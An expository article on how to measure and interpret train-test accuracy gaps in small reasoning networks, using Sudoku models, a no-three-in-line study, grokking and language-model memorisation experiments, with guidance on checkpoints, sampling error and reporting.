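# Train-test accuracy gaps in neural reasoning models: what a small, stable gap does and does not show

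## The gap, memorisation and the inference from one to the other

A neural network learns a task by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the known answers to a set of example problems, the training set. Researchers keep back a separate test set, which is not used to adjust the weights, to measure how well the network handles problems it has not met. The train-test gap is the network's accuracy on the training set minus its accuracy on the test set, in percentage points. A network that had only stored the answers to its training problems would have a very large gap. People therefore often take a small gap, especially one that stays small throughout training, as a sign that a network has learned the rule of its task rather than memorised the answers.

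### A Sudoku network and its gap

Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, trained several small networks to solve hard 9×9 Sudokus. Their training set held 1,000 puzzles, each with 1,000 altered copies. *Resample the Answer* (2026), which uses the same data, describes the alterations as symmetries that preserve the rules of Sudoku. For instance, swapping every 3 with every 7 gives a puzzle that looks different but is just as valid. The test set held 422,786 puzzles with no altered copies. Glass and colleagues scored the networks by exact-match accuracy, which counts a puzzle as solved only if every cell is right.

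Glass and colleagues' preferred network finished with 95.6% accuracy on training puzzles and 91.2% on test puzzles, a gap of 4.4 points. They then removed a running average that slows down changes in the network's working state. Training accuracy rose to 99.3% and test accuracy fell to 55.0%, widening the gap to 44.3 points. This is overfitting, in which a network fits its training problems more closely in ways that do not carry over to new ones. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of research on memorisation, describe overfitting as the stage of training at which performance on unseen data begins to fall after an initial rise. Glass and colleagues also saw that pattern in an older network they trained for comparison. Its test accuracy averaged 88.3% at its best checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved at one point in training) and 77.3% at the end, while its training accuracy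 kept climbing. Each checkpoint has its own gap, and a gap is stable if it changes little over a stated range of checkpoints.

The gaps of 4.4 and 44.3 points are approximate. Glass and colleagues logged training accuracy on batches of puzzles during the last 5% of training, while the weights were still changing, and measured test accuracy on a smoothed copy of the final weights. Strictly, both accuracies should be measured on the same saved model. Doing so could noticeably change the 4.4-point gap but would not eliminate the 44.3-point one.

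Sudoku is a structured reasoning task, as are mazes, arithmetic and logical deduction. The answers to such tasks follow from a fixed rule, so it makes sense to ask whether a network has learned that rule. The networks in this example are recursive reasoning models, which are small networks that apply the same layers repeatedly to refine an answer. As *One Model, Two Roles* (Shen, Su and Kyrillidis, 2026) explains, the repetition adds steps of computation without adding weights. Two such designs recur in this literature. The hierarchical reasoning model (HRM) has a fast module and a slow one. The tiny recursive model (TRM), the older network in the comparison above, has a single network of about 5 million weights, which maintains a draft answer and a separate working state. It revises the working state several times using the puzzle and the draft, then revises the draft. In the Sudoku experiments,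 one round took 21 passes through the network, and each test puzzle got 16 rounds, or 336 passes.

### Four ways to a correct answer

An accuracy figure counts a network's right answers but does not show how the network reached them. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) argues that a language model's correct answer may come from near-exact retrieval of stored text, from learned association, or from a search through intermediate steps, and that accuracy alone does not show which. A slightly different division is more useful for puzzles and arithmetic.

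Example memorisation is storing information about a single training problem, such as its answer. A network trained on 47 × 86 might return 4,042 without multiplying anything, and then fail on 47 × 87. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) reports a similar result in a Sudoku experiment, where a network fitted 1,000 training puzzles and their altered copies perfectly but solved only 6–8% of unseen ones. A formal measure, the leave-one-out memorisation score, compares a model's performance on a training example with and without that example in the training set.

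Solution recall is answering a new problem by recognising a solution or template that many training problems share. This is easy in small Sudokus. Only 288 completed 4×4 grids exist, but they give rise to more than 13 million puzzles, so a network can solve a new puzzle by matching its clues to a grid it has already learned. Gao and Huang (2026) found in *What must be built in?* that some of their networks largely did this. Nwadike and colleagues describe something similar in school mathematics, where a model that has seen 10,000 questions of one style may answer the next by completing a familiar pattern.

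A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the answer on the training distribution (the kind of problem the training set contains) but is not the task's rule. Suppose that in every addition problem in a training set, each column sums to nine or less. Adding each column separately, without carrying, then solves every training problem and every test problem generated in the same way, but it fails on 27 + 15, which requires a carry. A similar shortcut in Sudoku is to fill a cell only when one candidate digit remains for it. Gao and Huang checked by exhaustive enumeration that this method completes every 4×4 puzzle with a unique solution. Many 9×9 puzzles require other techniques as well.

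Rule learning means computing the answer by a procedure that is valid for all instances of the task, such as column addition with carrying, or a Sudoku search that tries a digit, follows its consequences and backs up when it hits a contradiction. A network using a valid procedure can still get answers wrong if it runs out of steps. When Glass and colleagues let their trained network run for 64 rounds instead of 16, its test accuracy rose from 91.2% to 96.7%, so some of its failures came from stopping too soon. Nwadike and colleagues set a stricter standard for what they call reasoning. They require a search whose length depends on the problem, and they would not count a network that had only learned to generalise correctly on a task such as addition. The looser standard is more relevant to the train-test gap, because the usual claim is that the network has learned the rule, whatever form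 the computation takes.

A single model can do several of these things at once. One of Gao and Huang's networks solved nearly all of the easiest puzzles on grids it had never seen, but relied on familiar grids for the harder ones. The mixture can also shift during training. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained image classifiers on real data and on random noise, and concluded that networks learn simple shared patterns first and memorise afterwards. Usynin and colleagues report evidence that learning patterns and memorising can depend on each other, since storing some of the rare cases in a data set that has many of them helps a model with similar cases later. So whether a network has memorised or learned the rule may have no single answer, and it is often better to ask problem by problem.

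Example memorisation does not help with a new test problem of the same kind as the training problems. Solution recall works if the problem's solution or template also occurs in the training set, a shortcut works if the pattern still holds, and the rule always works. Solution recall, a shortcut and the rule can therefore all produce a small gap.

### The inference in steps

The usual argument from a small gap runs like this.

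1. A model that has memorised its training problems does well on them and badly on problems it has not seen. *Open to test: whether a model can memorise and still do well on new problems.*
2. At every checkpoint, this model does about as well on the test problems, which it has not seen, as on the training problems. *Open to test: whether the measurement is sound, and whether the test problems are new in a sense that matters.*
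3. Therefore this model has not memorised its training problems.
4. Therefore it has learned the rule. *Open to test: whether a shortcut or solution recall would produce the same accuracies.*

Some authors stop at step 3, and the move to step 4 is often silent.

Arpit and colleagues describe the opening premise as the traditional view, in which a model with enough capacity memorises each example, overfits and then tests badly. They question it because networks with far more weights than training examples often test very well. Usynin and colleagues cite seven earlier works that tie memorisation to overfitting and define memorisation as the train-test gap. They consider that definition dated, partly because memorising particular examples can improve performance on new ones, and partly because memorisation usually sets in before overfitting does. They also object that the gap is an average,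 so it cannot identify which examples a model has stored.

A nearest-neighbour classifier shows how the premise can fail. It stores every training example and gives a new case the answer of the closest stored one. Arpit and colleagues call it a paradigm of memorisation. In its simplest form, it gets every training example right unless identical examples have different answers, and its test accuracy depends on how closely the test cases resemble the stored ones. When the test set is full of cases very similar to the training examples, the gap nearly disappears, even though the classifier only memorises.

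The argument depends heavily on what "unseen" means in step 2. Swapping the 3s and 7s in a training Sudoku gives a new string of digits but the same puzzle. Even with a properly new test set, step 3 claims too much if it means that the model has stored nothing. A network might store the answers to 300 of its 1,000 training puzzles and also be able to solve those 300 by the method it uses on new ones. The stored answers would then add nothing to its training accuracy, so they would not affect the gap. Step 4 needs the unstated premise that memorising single examples and learning the rule are the only two possibilities.

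### The no-three-in-line study

A clear published example is *Three Methods, One Problem* (Ramanathan, Joshi and colleagues, December 2025), which compared ways of attacking the no-three-in-line problem. The problem asks how many points fit on an n×n grid with no three on a straight line. No row or column can hold more than two, so 2n is an upper limit. One of the methods, PatternBoost, alternates between a greedy search, which always places the next point where it leaves the most cells available, and a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The search first builds a pool of 20,000 configurations. The transformer trains on the pool, learning to predict each configuration one point at a time, and then proposes 20,000 new ones. The search completes these proposals, the best configurations enter the pool, and the cycle repeats for 20 generations.

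Ramanathan and colleagues plot the transformer's loss on training and test data over 15,000 training steps. Loss here is a penalty that grows as the model gives a lower probability to the correct next point. Both losses fall to about 0.5 or lower by step 2,000 and settle near 0.1. They describe the gap as minimal throughout training and take it as confirmation that the transformer "learns reusable geometric patterns rather than memorizing training examples". Their reasoning follows steps 1 to 3, with loss in place of accuracy. "Throughout" is slightly overstated, since the losses they report start at 5.5 for training and 3.0 for test, though a test loss below the training loss is not a sign of memorising.

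Before each round of training, the authors expanded every configuration in the pool into its eight symmetric versions (four rotations and their mirror images). They do not state how they drew the test set, and how new its configurations were depends heavily on whether they drew it before or after this expansion. The pool keeps only one version of each configuration, so a test set drawn before the expansion would contain no rotated or reflected copies of training configurations. If they instead split the data at random after the expansion, one configuration at a time, and held out a tenth, almost every test configuration would have a rotated or reflected copy in the training set. For a test configuration with eight distinct versions, the chance that none of the other seven landed there is about one in ten million. The transformer receives each copy as a different sequence of cells, so a copy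 would not directly give it the answer, but the test set would be much less independent than a reader would assume.

The test data may have come from the same changing pool. Test loss jumped briefly around step 12,000, and the authors attribute this to the training pool being updated with better configurations, which made the task harder for a time. But updating the training pool would not make a fixed test set harder. If the test set did change with the pool, then after the first generation it could include configurations that the transformer had started and the greedy search had finished.

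The conclusion may well be true, and the paper contains better evidence for it than the gap. At 5,000 steps of 64 configurations per generation, the transformer saw each member of an expanded pool of up to 160,000 only about twice. Its layers have roughly 200,000 weights, little more than one per configuration. Each of these facts makes it unlikely that the transformer stored most configurations point by point. PatternBoost also reached the optimum of 28 points on the 14×14 grid although, according to the paper, it had no optimal examples to train on, so it was not simply reproducing its original data. The greedy search contributed to that result, but the paper reports no run of greedy search alone that would show how much.

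"Reusable geometric patterns" is also a weaker claim than rule learning. A transformer that had learned only the no-three-in-line rule would predict the next point poorly, because the rule permits almost every cell on a nearly empty grid. To reach a low loss, the model must have learned regularities produced by the procedure that built the pool, such as favoured openings and fragments that many configurations share. Those are reusable patterns, and using them to complete a test configuration would be solution recall.

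## How to measure the gap at one checkpoint

A train-test gap is the difference between one model's accuracy on training problems and its accuracy on test problems. It is meaningful only if the two measurements differ in nothing but the problems, and published figures, such as those of Glass and colleagues, often differ in other ways too. A sound measurement involves scoring the same saved model afresh on both sets.

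### The procedure

1. Load one checkpoint and keep its weights fixed. Some training programs store both the latest weights and a running average of recent ones, and the same version should answer both sets. The choice matters: as Jolicoeur-Martineau found in *Less is More* (2025), the paper that introduced TRM, the network solved 87.4% of hard Sudokus with averaging and 79.9% without it.
2. Switch off dropout, which disables a random part of the network at each training step to discourage overfitting. Most software libraries do this through a single setting, called evaluation mode.
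3. Switch off augmentation, the practice of altering training problems to make more of them. If the test puzzles are unaltered, the training accuracy should come from the original puzzles too.
4. Fix a sample of training problems. Draw it at random once and reuse it for every checkpoint, so that a change in the gap cannot come from a change of problems. A training set of 1,000 is small enough to score whole.
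5. Choose test problems that match the training sample in difficulty.
6. Run the network in the same way on both sets. This means the same number of recursion steps, the same decoding (the method of turning the network's output probabilities into an answer) and the same voting, if the final answer is the most common of several attempts.

### Matching difficulty

A random split gives two sets of similar difficulty, apart from chance differences, but other splits may not. The Keras library, for instance, has an option that holds out the last part of the data without shuffling it. If the problems are ordered from easy to hard, the held-out ones will be the hardest.

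Suppose a network solves every easy puzzle and 60% of hard ones, whether or not it trained on them. Its true gap is zero. If 30% of the training sample but only 20% of the test sample is easy, it will score 72% on the training sample and 68% on the test sample. The 4-point gap comes entirely from the difference in the share of easy puzzles.

To match two samples, an evaluator needs a measure of difficulty. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), who introduced HRM in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, counted how often a conventional Sudoku-solving program had to guess and back up. Their hard collection, Sudoku-Extreme, averaged 22 such backtracks per puzzle, against 0.45 for a recent set of handmade puzzles. They warn against using the number of given digits, because many puzzles with only 17, the minimum for a unique solution, are easy. For mazes, they used the length of the shortest path. The measure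 should not depend on the network under test, because picking test puzzles that the network solves as often as its training puzzles would remove the gap by construction.

You can also check the match directly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a null test, a comparison in which the true difference is known to be zero. The equivalent here is to score a second network that trained on neither sample. If it does 3 points better on the "training" problems, those problems are easier, and roughly 3 points of the first network's gap come from that difference in difficulty.

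### Matching the computation

Recursive reasoning models often run for different lengths in training and testing. HRM can stop work on a training puzzle early. According to Jolicoeur-Martineau, it used fewer than 2 rounds per Sudoku on average in training, but all 16 at test time. Wang and colleagues found that a network trained with a limit of 8 rounds became more accurate on Sudoku when they allowed it 16. Training accuracy measured on the shortened attempts would therefore tend to be too low, and the gap too small.

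Voting can have a larger effect. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) tested a public TRM checkpoint on 400 grid puzzles, each requiring the solver to infer a rule from a few examples. The official procedure runs the network on 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle and scores the most common answer. The checkpoint scored 40.00% this way and 29.25% with a single attempt at the original puzzle. Using voting on test puzzles but not on training puzzles could therefore hide a train-test gap of 10.75 points. The number of recursion steps had a much smaller effect on this benchmark, where accuracy was 38.25% after one step and levelled off at 40.50%.

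This checkpoint also takes each puzzle's identifier as input. When Roye-Azar and colleagues replaced the identifiers with blank or random ones, accuracy fell to zero. An evaluator who rescored the training puzzles with placeholder identifiers would get a meaningless figure, so extra inputs need the same care as the puzzles. Settings can also differ between tasks within one paper. Wang and colleagues used 1,000-version voting on the grid puzzles but a single pass on Sudoku and mazes.

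### Why the training log is not enough

Subtracting test accuracy from the running training accuracy that most training programs print can misstate the gap at a checkpoint. The Keras documentation explains why logged training loss is often higher than test loss, and the same reasons apply to accuracy. Dropout is active during training and off during testing. The logged figure is also an average over an epoch (one pass through the training data), during which the weights keep changing, whereas the test figure comes from the weights at the end.

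Suppose training accuracy climbs steadily from 90% to 96% during an epoch, and the final weights score 94% on the test set. The logged training accuracy will be the average over the epoch, about 93%, so the gap will appear to be −1 point when it is actually 2 points. This averaging may also be why the first logged training loss in the no-three-in-line study was higher than the test loss. The error shrinks once accuracy levels off, so it matters most early in training, when a small gap is easiest to mistake for a good sign.

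Augmentation affects the gap in two ways, one real and one an artefact of how training accuracy is logged. He, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Data Augmentation Revisited*, found that augmenting images made classifiers generalise better but fit their training data slightly less well, which narrows the gap. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) left augmentation out of its experiments partly because networks trained with it often could not fit their training data completely. The artefact arises because the logged accuracy is measured on the altered images, which can be harder than the originals. Scoring the unaltered training problems removes the artefact and leaves the real effect. The artefact is probably smaller for Sudoku than for images, since swapping digits does not make a puzzle logically harder, but this symmetry is not built into the network, which may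 still do better on some versions of a puzzle than others.

All of these differences usually lower the logged training accuracy, so the gap looks too small or even negative. This bias favours the claim that a network has not memorised its training data, which is a good reason to distrust a small gap from a training log.

### How the metric sets the size of the gap

Researchers score Sudoku networks either by exact match or by the share of cells they fill correctly. The same network can have a very different gap on each. A puzzle with 17 given digits has 64 blank cells. If a network gets each blank cell right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it solves the whole puzzle with probability p⁶⁴. The results for three pairs of per-cell accuracies are:

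| Per-cell accuracy, training / test | Per-cell gap (points) | Exact match, training / test | Exact-match gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% / 99.8% | 0.1 | 93.8% / 88.0% | 5.8 |
| 99% / 98% | 1 | 52.6% / 27.4% | about 25 |
| 90% / 80% | 10 | 0.1% / 0.0% | 0.1 |

At high accuracy, a gap of 1 point per cell becomes about 25 points in exact match. At low accuracy, a network that is 10 points better per cell on training puzzles than on test puzzles has an exact-match gap close to zero, because it solves almost no puzzles in either set. A small exact-match gap early in training may therefore mean only that the network cannot yet solve whole puzzles.

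Real errors tend to cluster in a few puzzles, because a wrong digit in one cell often causes wrong digits in the same row, column or box. If each failed puzzle has 16 wrong cells on average, per-cell accuracies of 99% and 98% correspond to exact-match accuracies of 96% and 92%. The gap is then 4 points, compared with 25 if errors were independent. There is no fixed conversion between the two metrics, so an evaluator should measure both.

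Per-cell accuracy also depends on which cells it includes. Counting the 17 given digits, which the network only has to copy, shrinks a 1-point gap on the blank cells to 0.8 points over the full grid.

For some tasks, the definition of a correct answer also affects the gap. Wang and colleagues count a maze answer as correct if the path is valid and as short as possible. A maze may have several shortest paths, and a scorer that accepted only the stored one would mark some good answers wrong. This would happen more often on test mazes, since a network may have learned the stored path for a training maze.

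### Sampling error

An accuracy measured on a sample of problems is an estimate, and its standard error is the typical size of the chance error in it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions. With n independent questions and an accuracy of p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the difference between two independent accuracies, it is:

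√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

If a network scores 97% on 1,000 training problems and 95% on 1,000 test problems, the measured gap is 2.0 points. The formula gives a standard error of √(0.0291/1,000 + 0.0475/1,000), or 0.88 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 3.7 points.

The formula fails when a network gets every sampled problem right, which is common on training sets, because it then gives a standard error of zero. A network that answers 1,000 out of 1,000 sampled problems correctly could still have a true accuracy of about 99.7%.

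To find how many problems a study needs, Miller gives a sample-size formula for comparing two models on the same questions. Adapted to two separate sets of equal size, it becomes:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / gap²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the stated size (80% power). Near 95% accuracy, detecting a 1-point gap with that power takes about 7,450 problems in each set. With 1,000 in each set, the smallest gap detectable with 80% power is about 2.7 points, so a study of that size can easily find "no significant gap" when the gap is 1 or 2 points. Someone who wants to claim that a gap is small should quote the upper end of its confidence interval rather than the absence of a significant difference.

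Comparisons between two models can be much more precise than this, because both models can answer the same questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses the example of a programming test of 164 questions on which models score about 50%. Comparing average scores as if they came from separate sets of questions gives a smallest detectable difference of about 11 points. Pairing the results question by question lowers this to 8, and averaging many answers to each question as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. Evaluators can't use pairing to measure a train-test gap, because no problem is in both sets. But they can use it to measure how the gap changes between two checkpoints, if they test both checkpoints on the same problems.

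### When the training set has no sampling error

If an evaluator scores all 1,000 training problems, the model's accuracy on its training set is known exactly, so all the sampling error comes from the test problems. In the example of 97% against 95%, the margin of error falls from 1.7 points to 1.4, and detecting a 1-point gap near 95% takes about 3,730 test problems.

With the 422,786 test puzzles of Sudoku-Extreme, the margin at 95% accuracy is less than 0.1 points, so sampling error hardly matters there. This applies only to the gap of one network. A claim about what would happen with a different 1,000 training puzzles needs new training runs on new puzzles.

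Scoring the whole training set removes all the error only if the network always gives the same answer to the same problem, as HRM and TRM do. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so its score can change between runs. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for error bars, notes that two evaluations of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models. Miller recommends asking each question several times and averaging the results. Each question should still count once. If the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions, two answers per question cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third compared with one, and four cut it by half. Miller also advises against making the model less random to steady the scores, because that changes the behaviour under study.

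### Related problems

The formulas above require independent results, a condition that altered copies of the same puzzle violate. If an evaluator scores 1,000 puzzles in 10 versions each and treats the 10,000 results as independent, the formula gives a standard error of 0.22 points at 95% accuracy. But if the model always solves either all versions of a puzzle or none, there are only 1,000 independent results, and the standard error is 0.69 points.

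The correction is to treat each family of related problems as one cluster. Miller computed standard errors with and without clustering for real tests. On a test of 250 school mathematics questions, each in several languages for a total of 2,500, clustering raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, clustering tripled it. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

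If the clusters are of equal size, a simple way to handle them is to average the results within each one and apply the usual formula to the averages. Another way is the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the existing results, with replacement, and records how much the gap varies among them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* resamples whole questions this way, with all their paraphrases, instead of single paraphrases. For Sudoku, the unit to resample would be a puzzle with all its altered copies. For arithmetic word problems made by putting new numbers into a template, it would be the template, which a group split also keeps on one side.

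### Variation between training runs

Training starts from random weights and takes the problems in a random order, so two runs of the same program produce different networks. Shen and colleagues trained eight versions of a small recursive network five times each, changing only the random seed, the number that determines these random choices. Depending on the version, the standard deviation of test accuracy across runs was 0.9 to 3.3 points on Sudoku and 1.6 to 6.4 points on mazes.

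Variation between training runs can far exceed the sampling error. The standard version averaged 71.0% on 1,000 mazes, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points between runs, while the sampling error of a single score was about 1.4 points. Even the average of five such runs is uncertain by nearly 8 points either way. A gap from one run therefore describes only that network and may be a poor guide to the design.

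Evaluators should compute the gap for each run and then average, because separate figures for training and test accuracy do not show how much the gap varies. For example, after 40,000 epochs of Sudoku training by Shen and colleagues, the standard deviation was 5.7 points for training accuracy and 10.4 for test accuracy. The gap's standard deviation could therefore be anywhere from 4.7 to 16.1 points, and would be near the low end if the runs that did well on training puzzles also did well on test puzzles.

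### Choosing the checkpoint

Many papers report the checkpoint with the highest test accuracy. This narrows the gap because it selects for high test accuracy but not for high training accuracy. Shen and colleagues state that all their accuracies are peaks on the test set, but for one version of their network they also give the accuracy without this selection. The best of ten checkpoints in each run averaged 55.3%, while the last of the ten averaged 53.8%, a difference of 1.5 points. The difference was 11 points for the older network that Glass and colleagues trained for comparison.

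Such a difference arises partly because some checkpoints are better than others and partly from luck with the particular test problems. If ten checkpoints had the same true accuracy of 95%, and each were scored on its own 1,000 problems, the best score would be about 1.1 points too high on average. Checkpoints are usually scored on the same problems and make many of the same mistakes, which reduces this overestimate. With 422,786 test puzzles it is negligible, so the 1.5 points above are almost entirely a real difference between checkpoints. The best score is then accurate for the selected checkpoint but overstates what the training method typically achieves.

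One good remedy is to fix the checkpoint before looking at any test results, for example by always using the last. Another is to choose the checkpoint using a validation set, a third group of problems set aside for this purpose, and then measure the gap on test problems that were not used to make that choice.

### What to state when reporting a gap

A reader can judge a reported gap only with the following information:

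- both accuracies, as well as the difference between them
- the metric, and what counts as a correct answer
- which checkpoint the authors scored, how they chose it, and whether they used averaged weights
- how many problems they scored in each set, and whether the training problems were the whole training set or a sample
- how they divided the problems between training and test, and how the two sets compare in difficulty
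- whether dropout and augmentation were off
- the number of recursion steps, the decoding method and any voting, for each set
- a confidence interval for the gap, with the unit of clustering if some problems are related
- the number of training runs, and the gap in each

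## How to read the gap over a whole training run

Researchers often cite a small gap at every checkpoint, not only the last, as evidence that a network has learned a rule. The extra checkpoints add much less evidence than you might expect from their number, but they do show that the evaluator did not pick one favourable moment. If both accuracies rose while the gap stayed small, they also show that whatever the network was learning from its training problems worked on the test problems too.

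### What a stable gap adds

Checkpoints from one run are not separate experiments. Each set of weights develops from the one before it, training uses the same problems throughout, and evaluators usually score every checkpoint on the same test set. If the errors in any two of the measured gaps have a correlation of ρ, the average of k gaps is only as precise as the average of this many independent ones:

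k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If the gaps at 20 checkpoints from one run have a correlation of 0.9, together they give about as much information as 1.1 independent measurements. Even with a correlation of 0.5, they give only as much as 1.9.

Some errors in measuring the gap also recur at every checkpoint. If the test set contains close copies of training problems, or is easier than the training set, the measured gap will be too small throughout the run, and its stability will make it look reliable.

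The gap is also known to be stable only over the part of training that the evaluator observed. Ten checkpoints from the first 10,000 steps don't show what the gap will be at step 100,000, and some of the changes described below take longer than that to appear.

### Five patterns

A gap can never exceed the training accuracy, and it can never exceed 100% minus the test accuracy. It is therefore small whenever a network solves almost nothing or almost everything, so a plot of both accuracies is much more informative than a plot of the gap alone. These are the main patterns a reader may meet, with invented figures:

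| Pattern | Training / test accuracy | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Both low | 3% / 2% | The network cannot do the task yet, and the gap could not be more than 3 points. |
| Both rising | 20% / 18%, then 80% / 77% | What the network learned in this range also works on the test problems. It could be the rule, a shortcut or solution recall. |
| Both at ceiling | 100% / 99% | The network solves both sets. It could store more training answers without changing the gap. |
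| Late divergence | 60% / 55%, then 95% / 50% | Further training helped only on the training problems. |
| Late convergence | 100% / 1%, then 100% / 99% | The network fitted its training problems first and found a method that works on new ones much later. |

One run can pass through several of these.

### A Sudoku run that diverged late

Shen and colleagues normally trained their recursive networks on Sudoku for 20,000 epochs. They trained one version, a control, for 40,000 epochs with five random seeds and scored it on the training and test sets every 2,000 epochs, which gave 20 checkpoints per run. This version carried an extra learned marker through the computation to signal which of its two internal states it was updating.

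Average exact-match accuracy on training puzzles rose from 2.2% at 2,000 epochs to 94.5% at 40,000. Test accuracy reached 53.8% at 20,000 epochs, peaked at 58.5% at 28,000 and fell to 50.0% by the end. The gap therefore grew from at most 2.2 points to 44.5. Shen and colleagues give exact training accuracy only for the first and last checkpoints and plot the rest, but the test results still put an upper limit on the gap in between. At 28,000 epochs, for example, it was at most 41.5 points, because training accuracy can't exceed 100%.

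Someone who stopped training at 2,000 epochs would have found a tiny gap and could have reported no sign of memorisation, although the networks could solve almost no puzzles. At 20,000 epochs, the usual end of training, test accuracy had not yet peaked, so no decline suggested overfitting. Someone who stopped at 28,000 would have reported the best result of the whole run, again without seeing a decline.

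The test loss was an earlier warning sign. It reached its minimum of 0.367 at 24,000 epochs, before test accuracy peaked, and rose to 0.488 by the end. Loss and accuracy can move in different directions because loss depends on the network's confidence. If the network lowers the probability of the correct digit from 10% to 1% in a cell it already gets wrong, its loss rises but its accuracy stays the same.

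The final gap is far too large to be due to chance across five runs, but the fall in test accuracy is less certain. The standard deviation between runs grew from 3.6 points at the peak to 10.4 at the end. The standard error of the 8.5-point fall is between 3.0 and 6.3 points, depending on how closely each run's two results are related. With only five runs, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.78 standard errors each way, so it barely excludes zero at best. Choosing the highest of 20 checkpoints as the starting point also exaggerates the fall somewhat. A real fall is still plausible, since Glass and colleagues' older network lost 11 points of test accuracy in the same way.

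### Grokking

In other runs the gap is very large for a long time and then closes. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with about 400,000 weights on small tables of arithmetic. One task was division modulo 97, in which the answer to x ÷ y is the number from 0 to 96 whose product with y leaves remainder x when divided by 97. The network trained on a random half of the table's 9,312 entries and had to fill in the rest. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no information about size or order.

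Training accuracy became nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely improved until about step 100,000 and took nearly 1,000,000 steps to catch up. Power and colleagues called this delayed improvement grokking. Between steps 1,000 and 100,000, the gap was stable at close to 99 points. An evaluator with 20 checkpoints from that range could correctly conclude that the network had not learned to divide, but not that it never would. Test loss would also have been misleading, because it rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before falling again.

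Power and colleagues chose this set-up to show how long the delay can be. They left out weight decay, which constantly pulls the weights towards zero and which they found especially helpful for generalisation on these tasks. Long delays were typical when the training set was only just large enough for the network to generalise at all. When the network trained on around 25–30% of another table, for combining permutations of five objects, reducing that share by one percentage point raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With larger training sets, the two accuracy curves stayed closer together.

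Some gaps did not close within the available training time. For example, the network did not generalise on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, even when trained on 95% of the table. The curves up to a given step therefore do not show whether a network that has only fitted its training data will later generalise.

Later work showed that grokking depends heavily on training conditions. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tables. They traced it to the overall size of the weights. Training loss is low for any sufficiently large weights, but test loss is low only in a middle range, so a network that starts with large weights can fit its training data quickly and then take a long time to reach that range. In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved that even linear regression with weight decay can fit its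 training data early and generalise only after a long delay. They also derived bounds on the delay and showed that changing the training settings can lengthen or remove it.

The delay has no single accepted explanation. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) lists competition between a memorising and a generalising solution as one hypothesis. Google's PAIR research group found that, in a small network whose inputs included irrelevant digits, most weights moved smoothly from the memorising solution to the generalising one. Test performance improved sharply only when weight decay removed the last connections to the irrelevant digits. A sudden change in the gap can therefore come from a gradual change in the network. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) adds that similar learning curves can have different causes.

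*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) compares delays between runs by counting the epochs from when training accuracy first reaches 99% to when accuracy on held-out problems first reaches 98%. It treats a model size as grokking consistently only if the delay is above zero for all ten random seeds.

The gap may reopen after it has closed. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained a small network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for 10 million steps without weight decay. Test accuracy began to rise quickly after about 100,000 steps, peaked at about 1 million and then fell to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect. An evaluator who stopped at 1 million steps would have seen ordinary late convergence. Prakash and Martin call the collapse anti-grokking and report a similar one in a transformer trained on modular addition. With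 weight decay, the digit network's test accuracy declined only very slightly. The collapse also coincided with unusual patterns in the weights, which they could detect without any training or test data.

### Memorisation without a change in the gap

In all these runs, the gap eventually changed. In other experiments, researchers measured memorisation separately and found that it could grow while the gap or the test accuracy hardly moved. Most of this work is on language models, and much of it uses perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens (words or pieces of words), it is:

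perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × the sum of log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token, given the tokens before it. Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives every correct token a probability of 1 has a perplexity of 1.

In *Memorization in NLP Fine-tuning Methods*, Mireshghallah, Uniyal and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on Wikipedia articles, newspaper text and emails. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller data set. After each of 20 epochs, they ran a membership inference test, which tries to identify the training texts by comparing the probabilities that the fine-tuned and original models assign to each text. They set the test to wrongly flag at most 10% of unseen texts and recorded the share of training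 texts it correctly identified.

They found three phases. At first, the model got better at predicting unseen text, and the test identified more of the training texts. In the middle phase, which they call "memorization only", perplexity on unseen text and the train-test gap were both stable, but the test kept identifying more training texts. In the last phase, the model overfit. The stable gap in the middle phase was therefore not evidence that memorisation had stopped.

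The fine-tuning method also had a large effect on memorisation but little effect on performance on unseen text. On Wikipedia, the test identified 19.2% of training texts when Mireshghallah and colleagues updated the whole model and 81.6% when they updated only its last layer. The perplexities on unseen text were 23.05 and 23.93 respectively. The test is probably so sensitive partly because it compares the fine-tuned model with the original, which cancels out differences in how predictable the texts are. It can then detect a small but consistent advantage on training texts that hardly affects an average.

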